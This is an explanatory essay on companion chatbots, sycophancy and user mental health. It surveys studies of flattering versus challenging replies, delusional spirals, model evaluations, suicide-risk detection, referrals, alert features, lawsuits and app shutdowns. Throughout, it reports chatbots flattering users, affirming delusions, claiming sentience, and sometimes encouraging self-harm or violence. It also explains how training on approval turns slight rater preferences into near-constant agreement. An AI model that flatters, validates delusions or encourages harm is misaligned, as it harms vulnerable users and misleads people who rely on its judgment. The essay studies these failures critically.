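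Withdrawing a companion chatbot from a dependent user requires the most evidence. There must be evidence that the attachment is harming the user and that the user will do better without the chatbot, even after any grief at losing it. None of these trials took a chatbot away from someone who depended on it. Most of the people who gave up Replika after three weeks were not attached to it.

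## Does it help when a chatbot challenges its user?

In experiments on everyday quarrels, people who talked to a chatbot that didn't just take their side came away less sure they were right and more willing to make up. They also rated the chatbot slightly lower than other participants rated a flattering one. The evidence on delusions is weaker. Chatbots have agreed with many false beliefs, and some newer models do this much less often, but no trial has shown that a chatbot's disagreement can help a person give up a delusion.

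### How training on approval produces flattery

Companies train chatbots partly on what people like. The chatbot writes two replies to the same message, and a person picks the better one. The company uses many thousands of these choices to train a second system, called a reward model, to predict which replies people will prefer. The company then repeatedly adjusts the chatbot so that the reward model scores its replies higher. Companies can also use ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs up, in this process.

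A chatbot can learn to flatter users without anyone asking for flattery. Suppose people compare a reply that sides with the user to one that gently disagrees, and pick the first 55 times out of 100. A reward model trained on these choices learns to score agreement slightly higher. Training then pushes the chatbot towards whichever reply scores higher, so a slight preference can turn into agreement almost every time.

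In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. According to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, the company said the model had also been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", and that it hadn't caught the problem before release. OpenAI later reported that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% with GPT-5.

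*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "social sycophancy" for a model's affirmation of a user's actions or self-image. This is harder for raters to catch than agreement with a factual error. A careful rater can mark a chatbot down for agreeing that Nice is the capital of France, but no rater can check whether a user's sister was being selfish at Christmas, and the person rating the reply is often the person it flatters. Social sycophancy can also take the form of disagreement. If a woman writes that she thinks she did something wrong, a reply that she did what was right for her both contradicts and flatters her.

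Cheng and colleagues gave eleven models 2,000 Reddit posts in which voters had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one person who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human answer explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish with them, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". The researchers acknowledge that the human answers probably reflect American norms, but the voters would have to be wrong in about half of these cases for the models to be right.

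### Experiments on real quarrels

The same researchers asked 800 people to recall a conflict of their own that resembled one of four everyday examples, and to discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a model that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, and others to a model the researchers had made less agreeable. On seven-point scales, people who used the more agreeable model rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right than the others did, and were about half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

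Participants nevertheless rated the agreeing model's replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Each person used only one model, so nobody compared the two side by side.

In a companion experiment, 804 people read an invented dilemma with a single reply and answered as if they were the person in it. The differences were larger (62% for feeling in the right and 28% for willingness to make amends), perhaps because people change their minds more easily about a stranger's quarrel. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people in all.

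The agreeing model mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to consider their point of view. This may explain much of the effect, because someone who spends eight rounds discussing only their own feelings has little reason to call the other person.

These experiments show that the two kinds of chatbot lead people to different conclusions. But no third group went without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from challenge. They also measured what people intended to do rather than what they did. Feeling less in the right is an improvement only for people who were wrong, and the researchers couldn't know who was at fault in the participants' own quarrels.

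In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let people choose among styles of reply. Most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not for the quality of its advice. By the end of a three-week study, one of the team's five, users of sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-life interactions.

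Defenders of adult choice can point out that people are entitled to prefer a sympathetic listener. If Ruth asks her companion chatbot to let her complain about Dana for ten minutes, it can do so. But if she asks whether she was unfair to Dana, she wants an honest answer, and flattery only looks like one. Requiring companies to train their models not to flatter users protects her choice more than it restricts it.

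### Delusional spirals

In a delusional spiral, a user's false belief and a chatbot's replies strengthen each other over a long period. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, the Human Line Project, and some had appeared in news stories. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and most of the chats were with GPT-4o. The researchers used a language model to label every message for the features they were studying, and its labels matched the majority of human raters on 78% of a test sample.

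The chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and in 21% they implied that they were sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages had some sycophantic feature, but the researchers counted summaries of what the user had just said as sycophantic, and good listeners also give these.

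The chatbots responded inconsistently to dangerous statements. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of these, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 10%. One participant died by suicide. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbots discouraged violence after only 17% of them. The paper gives two figures, 17% and 33%, for how often the chatbots encouraged violence.

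The logs can't show that chatbots caused the delusions. The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, and they had no comparison group of similar people who talked to a chatbot just as much and stayed well. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message, but a user's devotion could explain both the romantic message and the longer conversation.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used logs from 19 people to examine how users and chatbots influenced each other. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades with every turn. They estimated how much users and chatbots affected each other's messages and their own later ones. The logs fitted this model much better than one in which chatbots only echoed their users. Users had a strong but brief effect on chatbots, while chatbots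 had a weaker, longer-lasting effect on users.

The largest accumulated effect was that of the chatbot's delusional messages on its own later ones. On average, they roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional. This finding rests on the order of the messages, so it doesn't prove that the earlier ones caused the later ones. For example, several nights without sleep might make the user's messages more extreme while the chatbot followed along. An experiment could settle the question, but the researchers consider it unethical. If their estimates are roughly right, a chatbot should challenge the user before it has spent long agreeing.

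Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports of harm, about half of them from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions, and 50 of those mentioned the chatbot validating the beliefs. The survey did not systematically record validation, so we can conclude little from the other 52 reports. These reports also came through the Human Line Project, so the studies may partly describe the same people.

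None of this research shows how common spirals are. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than half a million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them would have been ill even if they had never used a chatbot.

### What broke the spirals

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, came to believe in May 2025 that he and ChatGPT had invented mathematics that could break encryption. According to NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he doubted this at first and told the chatbot that he hadn't finished high school. It replied that this gave him a unique perspective. He became less certain when the authorities he had warned didn't answer. He then took the claims to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which eventually told him they were impossible.

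Two more users came out of their spirals after seeing news coverage of Brooks. James, who had spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, recognised himself in a newspaper article. Chad Nicholls had spent six months building a therapy chatbot on ChatGPT's advice when he saw a television report.

ChatGPT told Micky Small that her soulmate would meet her on a beach. Nobody came, but she went on believing. Her spiral ended about a month later, when she waited in a bookstore for the same person, who again didn't appear.

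In each case, the decisive evidence came from outside the conversation. Small and Nicholls had both asked ChatGPT whether what it told them was real, and it had said yes. For *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who had been through spirals and found that participants had rejected the concerns of those around them, including their families. Someone else's story may persuade a person when a worried wife can't, because readers can draw the conclusion for themselves.

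A chatbot's challenge helped only one of these four people, Brooks. That chatbot hadn't spent weeks agreeing with him, and he had already begun to doubt. Interviews like these also miss people who are still in a spiral, and the same evidence may not have been enough for them.

### How recent models respond

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested models on 589 real conversation histories from 18 people who had been through delusional spirals. They gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages and had another model score its next reply. They counted a reply as delusional if the chatbot endorsed a delusion, claimed sentience or abilities it lacked, or talked of awakening and similar mystical themes.

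| Source of reply | Delusional replies | Replies claiming or affirming a bond with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in the original conversations | 86% | 67% |
| GPT-4o, replayed | 50% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 11% |

The researchers chose these histories because they contained harmful behaviour, so the rates in ordinary chats would be much lower. The large gap between GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 suggests that companies have a lot of control over this behaviour. But newer and larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 affirmed a bond with the user in 27% of replies, compared with 14% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

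Several chatbot behaviours got worse in longer conversations. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm 30% of the time, and 41% of the time once the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation. A company that tests only short exchanges will therefore overestimate how safe its chatbot is for the people who use it most.

A model can stop endorsing delusions without challenging them. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of twenty turns each, with another AI playing the user. In the ordinary ChatGPT app, GPT-5 produced about a third as much flattery, escalation and other harmful behaviour as GPT-4o, but it still rarely pushed back. GPT-4o produced nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, the connection software developers use, as in the app. Most researchers test models through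 the API, so their results may not describe what users see.

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would notice a user's gradual decline in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*. In late 2025 they sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, in which a stressed and isolated man slid towards psychosis. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 never recognised that he was becoming ill. The two versions of GPT-5.1 settled on a clinical view of his condition only in the third or fourth week, and never suggested that he take a break from the chatbot. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the problem on day 5 and combined emotional support with advice to step back. The man's messages were fixed in advance, so the test can't show whether any of these replies would have helped him.

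### "All my friends secretly despise me"

Suppose a user named Leo writes that all his friends secretly despise him. He has just seen photos of four of them having dinner without him on Saturday.

A chatbot could reply that this sounds incredibly painful and that Leo deserves friends who value him. This seems kind and contains no obvious falsehood, but it treats his guess about his friends as a fact. It gives him another reason to avoid them without encouraging him to find out why they didn't invite him.

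The chatbot could instead tell Leo that his friends don't despise him. But it has never met them, so it can't know this, and Leo will notice. He will probably defend his belief by listing more evidence for it. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective, and most people with ordinary worries don't like being contradicted.

A better reply would say that seeing the photos must have hurt, and that being left out of a dinner is different from being despised. It could ask whether any of the four had been in touch recently, and whether he could think of another reason for the dinner. Then it could suggest a test, such as telling the friend he trusts most that he saw the photos and would have liked to come.

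The test is useful because the answer could be good or bad. The four may have been planning his birthday, or they may be angry that he cancelled on them three times, in which case he has learned something true and can apologise. The chatbot hasn't promised him a happy answer, so a bad one won't mean it misled him. If Leo decides that a friendly answer would only prove how well they hide their contempt, no evidence could change his mind. The chatbot should then stop debating and encourage him to talk to someone he trusts or a professional.

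This approach resembles therapy for psychosis, where examining the evidence is central to weakening a delusion. In the simulated conversations of *AI Psychosis* (2026), delusional language escalated much less when the chatbot adjusted its replies to signs of delusion in the user's messages. Researchers could compare the three replies in a trial with people who have ordinary worries like Leo's, and ask them a week later whether they had spoken to their friends.

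### When challenge backfires

A chatbot that challenges a user may be wrong about the facts, because it usually has only the user's account, and the user may have understood the situation correctly. If a woman writes that her husband reads her messages and controls her money, asking her to consider his point of view could help keep her in danger. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists a press report about a woman with well-controlled schizophrenia who stopped her medication after a chatbot told her she "wasn't actually schizophrenic". A chatbot that has misjudged the situation does less harm by asking what happened than by asserting what is true.

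A chatbot can also challenge someone too soon. In the 30-message test, Claude Haiku 4.5 began describing the man's state in clinical terms on day 3. By then he had slept badly, worried that someone was watching him through his devices, and asked whether companies could track people closely enough to influence them. Many healthy people have the same worry. On 28 of the 30 days, Haiku advised him to step away from the chatbot. A real user might well have switched to a more agreeable one.

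Someone sobbing at two in the morning is in no state to weigh evidence about her friends, and asking her for it can sound like disbelief. The chatbot should comfort her first and wait until the next day to discuss the belief, unless she is in danger and needs crisis help. Even a successful challenge can hurt. Brooks had suicidal thoughts after ChatGPT finally admitted that none of it was real. A chatbot that helps someone give up a belief that has absorbed them for weeks should encourage them to have another person with them, and should stay available right afterwards.

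Cultural misreadings are harder to notice, because the chatbot's assumptions may seem like common sense to the people who trained it. Small believed in past lives before her spiral began, as many Hindus and Buddhists do. A chatbot that treated this belief as a symptom would have insulted her and probably lost her trust. It needed instead to question the claim that a particular woman would walk into a particular bookstore.

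When a chatbot challenges a user about his family, it may judge him by norms he doesn't share. An American advice columnist might tell a 30-year-old man to stop letting his parents choose where he lives, while he sees the arrangement as ordinary loyalty. If a company makes its chatbot less agreeable by training it on American raters' idea of good advice, the chatbot may lecture him on independence. It would be better for the chatbot to ask what he thinks he owes his parents and challenge him by that standard.

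## Can a chatbot tell who needs help, and does referral reach them?

Software can pick out many users who write openly about suicide. Such users are rare, however, so most of the people it flags will probably be in no danger, and companies need a response that does little harm when the software is wrong. Emotional dependence is harder to detect, because much of the evidence is in the user's life outside the chat. Referring users to a helpline doesn't address the fear of worrying other people, which leads many to confide in a chatbot in the first place.

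### How many users show signs of crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) what share of ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The table applies these estimates to the 900 million weekly users that the company reported four months later in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
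|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million |

The last column is a rough guide, since the shares may have changed and some people belong in more than one row. OpenAI also warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the results a lot. If its software wrongly flagged 0.1% of safe users, those mistakes alone would equal about two thirds of the figure for suicide. But the suicide figure covers only explicit signs, so it leaves out people who only hint at their plans or never mention them.

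Users may still tell a chatbot things they tell no one else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts before her death but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. Her parents saw that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and at first attributed this to her job search.

### Why most alarms would be false

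Suppose a million people use a chatbot and 1,500 of them are at risk of suicide, the same share as in OpenAI's estimate. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | At risk | Not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 |

About 12% of the detector's 11,335 alarms are correct. It rarely flags a safe person, but there are so many safe people that false alarms outnumber correct ones. The people wrongly flagged might include a novelist writing a death scene, a nurse asking about overdoses and a woman whose brother killed himself. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

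If the detector wrongly flagged only one safe person in a thousand, 57% of its alarms would be right. A company could achieve that rate by improving the detector or by requiring stronger evidence before it flags anyone. Requiring stronger evidence would cause the detector to miss more people at risk than the original 150.

With seven false alarms for every correct one, a mild response makes sense but a severe one usually doesn't. Showing a phone number on the screen takes up only a few seconds of the novelist's time. If the company cut off everyone it flagged, nearly 10,000 people who weren't at risk would lose their conversations, and the 1,350 people at risk would lose theirs at the worst time. Calling a user's family could be even worse, because a violent husband might learn what his wife has said about him.

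On these numbers, a response does more good than harm only if it helps each person at risk over seven times as much as it hurts each safe person. A call that saved someone's life would easily meet this threshold, but most calls wouldn't save a life, because most people who think about suicide don't attempt it. Users who expected such calls might also stop telling the chatbot anything.

Human reviewers could dismiss many of the false alarms, but with 900 million users, this detector would raise about ten million alarms a week. Reading them at five minutes each would take more than 21,000 full-time staff.

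### Recognising risk and responding to it

Sometimes a message looks dangerous only because of what came before it. A question about the strongest painkillers sold without a prescription is ordinary, unless the same person wrote a few days earlier that they couldn't go on. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can use these notes in a later conversation, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

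In OpenAI's own tests on suicide and self-harm, this update improved the rate of safe replies by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good, but an occasional mistake in one could make the chatbot wary of someone who had only been discussing a film.

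In OpenAI's automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 91% for replying as the company wanted, up from 77% for the previous version. Such scores can't be exact because clinicians disagree about what a good reply is. When OpenAI had clinicians rate replies in sensitive conversations, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

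### Why dependence is harder to detect

A person can state a plan for suicide in one message, but one message will rarely show that someone has become dependent.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional overreliance, meaning reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. The researchers found at least one of these behaviours in 63% of 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They found harm linked to the relationship, ranging from anger at a reply to dependency, in 10.5%.

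The 63% figure counts ordinary uses of companion apps, so it is not an estimate of dependence. The two most common behaviours were telling the chatbot about one's private life and treating it as a genuine companion, which is what people download these apps to do. Ruth probably does both every night. Another listed behaviour was distress when the chatbot failed to play its part. In one example, a man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him and became angry, as most people would, when it responded by asking his name.

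Two behaviours came closer to dependence, but they were very rare. Users indicated five times that they had no need to talk to other people, and one message showed compulsive return to the chatbot. The researchers tested three openly available language models as detectors. At least one version worked fairly well for the other 12 behaviours, but none ever detected these two. With only six examples, this doesn't prove that software can't learn to detect such behaviour, but it gives no evidence that it can.

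The test also made detection easier than it would be in practice, because one message in five was a real example. Suppose a detector found 90% of the real examples in that test, and 90% of its flags were right. It would have wrongly flagged 2.5% of the other messages. Users described the chatbot as uniquely able to meet their needs in only 16 of the 12,726 messages they wrote. On all of those messages, the same detector would raise about 14 correct flags and 318 wrong ones.

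Role-play also makes detection harder. The researchers removed 41 of the original 155 transcripts by hand because they consisted only of role-play. A detector running on a companion app would have to distinguish automatically between a user who means "I can't live without you" and one who is writing it as a character's line.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend acting on behaviours that recur and combine, rather than on isolated signs. Their data support this, since five conversations contained 61% of the messages they marked as signs of overreliance.

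Another approach is to check the conversation for cues that encourage attachment. SHIELD, a checker of this kind, caught 59% of inappropriate replies in its test, but its performance depends heavily on its instructions. Ben-Zion and colleagues found that it cut the share of conversations containing inappropriate content from 12.9% to 5.2% when given detailed definitions of each problem, and to 9.0% when given only the problems' names. With only the names, it also interrupted fewer harmless conversations, so a company has to decide whether it is worse to miss inappropriate content or to interrupt harmless conversations.

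In *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots*, Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025) had Claude write 30 conversations. Ten showed a growing one-sided attachment, ten were sycophantic without attachment, and ten were neither. A Claude model then judged each conversation five times after every message. When all five verdicts had to agree, the judging model caught all ten attachments, usually within the first few messages, and raised no false alarms. It also blocked six of the sycophantic conversations when a majority was enough.

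A perfect score on 30 conversations is limited evidence. A checker that wrongly blocked one harmless conversation in ten would still have about a one in eight chance of making no mistakes on 20 harmless conversations. Conversations written to illustrate attachment are also probably clearer than real ones. The method uses about ten times as much text processing as an ordinary chatbot, which would be expensive for a company with millions of users.

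Other work is at an earlier stage. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that is using court documents and simulated users to look for the right moment to step in as a user's attachment grows.

Until detectors improve, a chatbot can ask heavy users whether they have tried to cut down and whether they see less of other people. Some will answer dishonestly, and some won't have noticed a change. But asking does little harm to someone who is fine, so a company needs much weaker evidence to ask than to restrict someone's use.

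### Why people tell a chatbot instead of a person

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. About half had wished they were dead or thought of killing themselves in the past year. Most (71%) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both.

The most common reason for turning to AI, chosen by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Fear of being judged or misunderstood came next, at 53%. Only 31% said they couldn't afford professional help, and 29% said they couldn't get it soon enough. The questionnaire offered more reasons related to other people than to access, which may have exaggerated the gap. Still, only 40% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, which means many people had someone and chose not to burden them.

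This is worrying because some psychologists think that feeling like a burden contributes to suicidal thoughts. A person who tells only a chatbot also never finds out how a friend would have reacted. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and overestimated the inconvenience to them. But those experiments didn't involve suicidal people, and some families would react badly.

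A fifth of participants feared what might happen if they told a professional. One cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, who would have nobody else to look after him if his spouse went into hospital. Advice to call a doctor doesn't address this person's reason for not calling one.

### Whether referrals lead to help

In the survey, 89% of participants had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support. There was no clear evidence that people who reported these suggestions were more likely to report contacting a professional afterwards. But the estimate was imprecise, and their odds of doing so could plausibly have been anywhere from a third lower to nearly double.

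Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. They also predicted contact with a professional better than professional referrals did.

One likely explanation is that most participants were already in treatment, so advice to get professional help added nothing new. The link with friends is also open to doubt. A chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a sister if the user has mentioned a kind one, and someone with a kind sister is more likely to call her anyway. The researchers relied on participants' memories of the past year and didn't see the conversations. The results justify testing friend referrals but not yet dropping helplines.

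A company could run that test without denying anyone help. It could give every user in distress the crisis number and also offer a random half of them help writing a message to someone they trust. The next day, the chatbot would ask both groups whether they had spoken to anyone. Some people, perhaps including those in the most trouble, wouldn't answer, but the results would be far more useful than the referral counts that several American states now require.

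Participants also ranked six ways for a chatbot to respond to a user who says they are thinking of killing themselves. The top-ranked response was to acknowledge the user's statement and then show standard crisis resources. Opinion was split on immediately connecting the user to a human, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last. Participants with recent suicidal thoughts were less keen than others on resources and handovers, relative to replies that continued the conversation.

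This doesn't show that connecting them to a human would be wrong, since people in danger can refuse help that would save them. But users who dislike a response may hide their thoughts next time to avoid it. Of all survey participants, 54% also said a chatbot had encouraged something harmful, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief. Among the 21 who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, 19 said so.

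### When a referral feels like rejection

Someone who has just admitted to wanting to die may take a stock message with a phone number as the end of the conversation. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that an abrupt refusal can leave the user ashamed or abandoned and less likely to ask for help again. Their article is a proposal based on users' accounts and ideas from counselling, so it can't show how often this happens.

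A referral can also hurt by pointing to help the user can't get. In one conversation that Nguyen and colleagues studied, a chatbot encouraged a woman to see a therapist instead of trying to work things out alone. She replied that she was starting to hate herself and couldn't afford a therapist.

Ni and Yang want chatbots to explain their limits before a crisis arises. In a crisis, the chatbot would acknowledge the person's distress, say plainly what it can't do, offer a few options and help plan the next step. This seems better than a stock message, but some of the suggested wording is misleading. For example, the chatbot would offer to continue "within what's safe for both of us", although it is in no danger itself. The procedure also has so many steps that someone in immediate danger might not get a phone number soon enough. The chatbot should give the number early and keep talking with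 the person.

A better referral for the person looking after a husband with Alzheimer's would start with the chatbot asking what makes it hard to call. It could explain what happens when someone contacts a crisis line, then help the person think of a neighbour or relative who could sit with the husband for an afternoon. If the person was afraid of burdening a friend, the chatbot could help write a short message asking whether the friend had time to talk. It shouldn't promise that the friend will respond well, or assume that every relative is safe to tell.

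### Alerting someone the user trusts

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, introduced in May 2026, that lets adult users name one person whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. The contact must accept the role within a week. If the software later detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways for the user to contact them first. Trained reviewers then read the case. If they share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message, without details of the chat, saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in with the user.

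The human review makes alerts much more accurate. Suppose reviewers looked at the 11,335 alarms in the earlier example, passed on 90% of the correct ones and dismissed 95% of the false ones. They would send 1,714 alerts, 71% of them correct. They would also dismiss the alarms for 135 people who were at risk.

The arrangement is also easy to justify to people who want adults to make their own choices, because users agree to it while they are well, choose the contact themselves and can remove that person at any time. It is much less intrusive than calling the police. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

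Its main weakness is that it probably misses many of the people in the survey, because someone who hides their despair to avoid worrying a friend is unlikely to name that friend as a contact. It is also slow for an emergency, since OpenAI aims to finish its reviews within an hour. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says the feature is not an emergency service.

Reviewers can also fall behind. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

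In 2025 OpenAI introduced alerts to parents for linked teenage accounts, but a report covered by Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, found that the alerts had failed. In the same month Common Sense Media, a child safety group, called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after its tests found failures in five areas, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. An alert system that fails can be worse than none if parents who trust it watch less closely.

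### Warnings that allegedly led to no action

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death. AI Humanist, a newsletter whose author read the full complaint, reports that the parents allege ChatGPT assisted and encouraged him.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet never stopped a conversation or sent one to a human reviewer. It also says ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. OpenAI replied that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats, which need more context.

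If the allegation about the flags is true, the software detected the danger but the company had no adequate plan for acting on it. In the earlier example, one alarm meant a 12% chance that the user was at risk. If a second, independent check of the same accuracy also flagged that user, the chance would rise to about 92%. Repeated flags on one person's messages aren't independent, because if a user's novel about suicide triggers one false alarm, it will probably trigger more. But hundreds of flags would still be a very good reason for somebody to read the conversation.

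Soon after the parents sued, OpenAI said it had started sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). That may improve the reply, but it doesn't involve another person.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of her complaint, he became deeply attached to a persona, experienced it as a romantic partner and withdrew from life offline. Garcia told a US Senate hearing in 2025 that the chatbot never urged him to talk to a human when he confided suicidal thoughts, and that the platform had no way to notify an adult. The alleged warning signs included his growing attachment as well as his talk of suicide, and his family could have seen him withdrawing even if the company could not. The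 two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether the company should have acted.

The courts have not settled how far OpenAI is responsible in cases like Adam's. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes families who are finding out in a San Francisco courtroom whether the law can hold the company responsible at all. By December 2026 the city's Superior Court had 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In the case it describes, a father alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to kill himself. A detector designed to identify explicit plans might flag very little in a conversation about whether life has any meaning.

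## What has happened when companions were taken away

Researchers have not run a trial that involved taking a companion away from someone who depended on it, but companies have done this to large numbers of people at once. The five best-known cases happened between 2023 and 2026. Some users grieved intensely, many tried to rebuild what they had lost, and a few decided to do without a companion. Researchers recorded some of these reactions in the first days and weeks, but almost nobody followed up months later to see whether the same people were better or worse off.

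### Replika's erotic roleplay, February 2023

In early February 2023, the chatbots on Replika, a companion app made by Luka, stopped taking part in erotic roleplay. Luka gave no warning, so users found out when previously affectionate chatbots changed the subject. Many had paid about $70 for a year's subscription that included romance. Italy's data-protection regulator had just acted against the app, and users suspected this was the reason for the change. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said the company wanted to make the app safer.

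These users kept their account, the persona's name and the chat history, and could still talk to the persona about anything except sex. But many wrote that it had become somebody else, and the volunteers who ran Replika's Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March, about seven weeks after the change, Luka let everyone who had joined before February return to the old version. Kuyda wrote that the only way to make up for the loss was to give people their partners back as they had been.

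In a 2024 Harvard Business School working paper, *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, Julian De Freitas, Noah Castelo and colleagues compared posts on the Reddit forum from before and after the change, then ran experiments in which people responded to a described change in a companion. In both, people who thought it was no longer the same companion mourned more and valued the new version less. Users they surveyed also felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and said they would mourn it more than other products they owned.

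The forum posts described real losses, but only those of people who chose to write. The experiments could show cause and effect, but only for an imagined loss, and people often misjudge how long a loss will hurt. Even so, the finding about identity explains how removing one feature could feel like losing a whole partner.

### Soulmate, September 2023

In September 2023, Soulmate's owner announced that it would close the app at the end of that month for business reasons. The personas stopped working for everyone, and users kept only what they had copied out.

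The communications researcher Jaime Banks surveyed users with open questions while the closure was happening. Dozens answered, and Banks sorted their replies by theme in *Deletion, departure, death* (2024). Some users saw the closure as the loss of a piece of software, while others felt that someone had left or died. Reactions ranged from indifference to devastation, and some people were already trying to recreate the companion on another app.

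Banks surveyed users while Soulmate was closing, so they didn't have to describe their feelings from memory. But the survey couldn't show how long their grief lasted, and it probably underrepresented indifferent users, who had little reason to respond.

### Character.AI's under-18s, November 2025

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. It was facing questions from regulators and parents, and lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. The company apologised to its younger users and shortened their daily chat time in stages, which no other company in these cases did. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters.

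Adults kept full access, so this is the only one of the five cases in which the company removed access only from the users it wanted to protect. It is also the only one in which each user had a known return date, their 18th birthday. A user aged 17 and a half who still cared about the character could return to it after six months, but a 13-year-old had to wait five years, which is effectively permanent.

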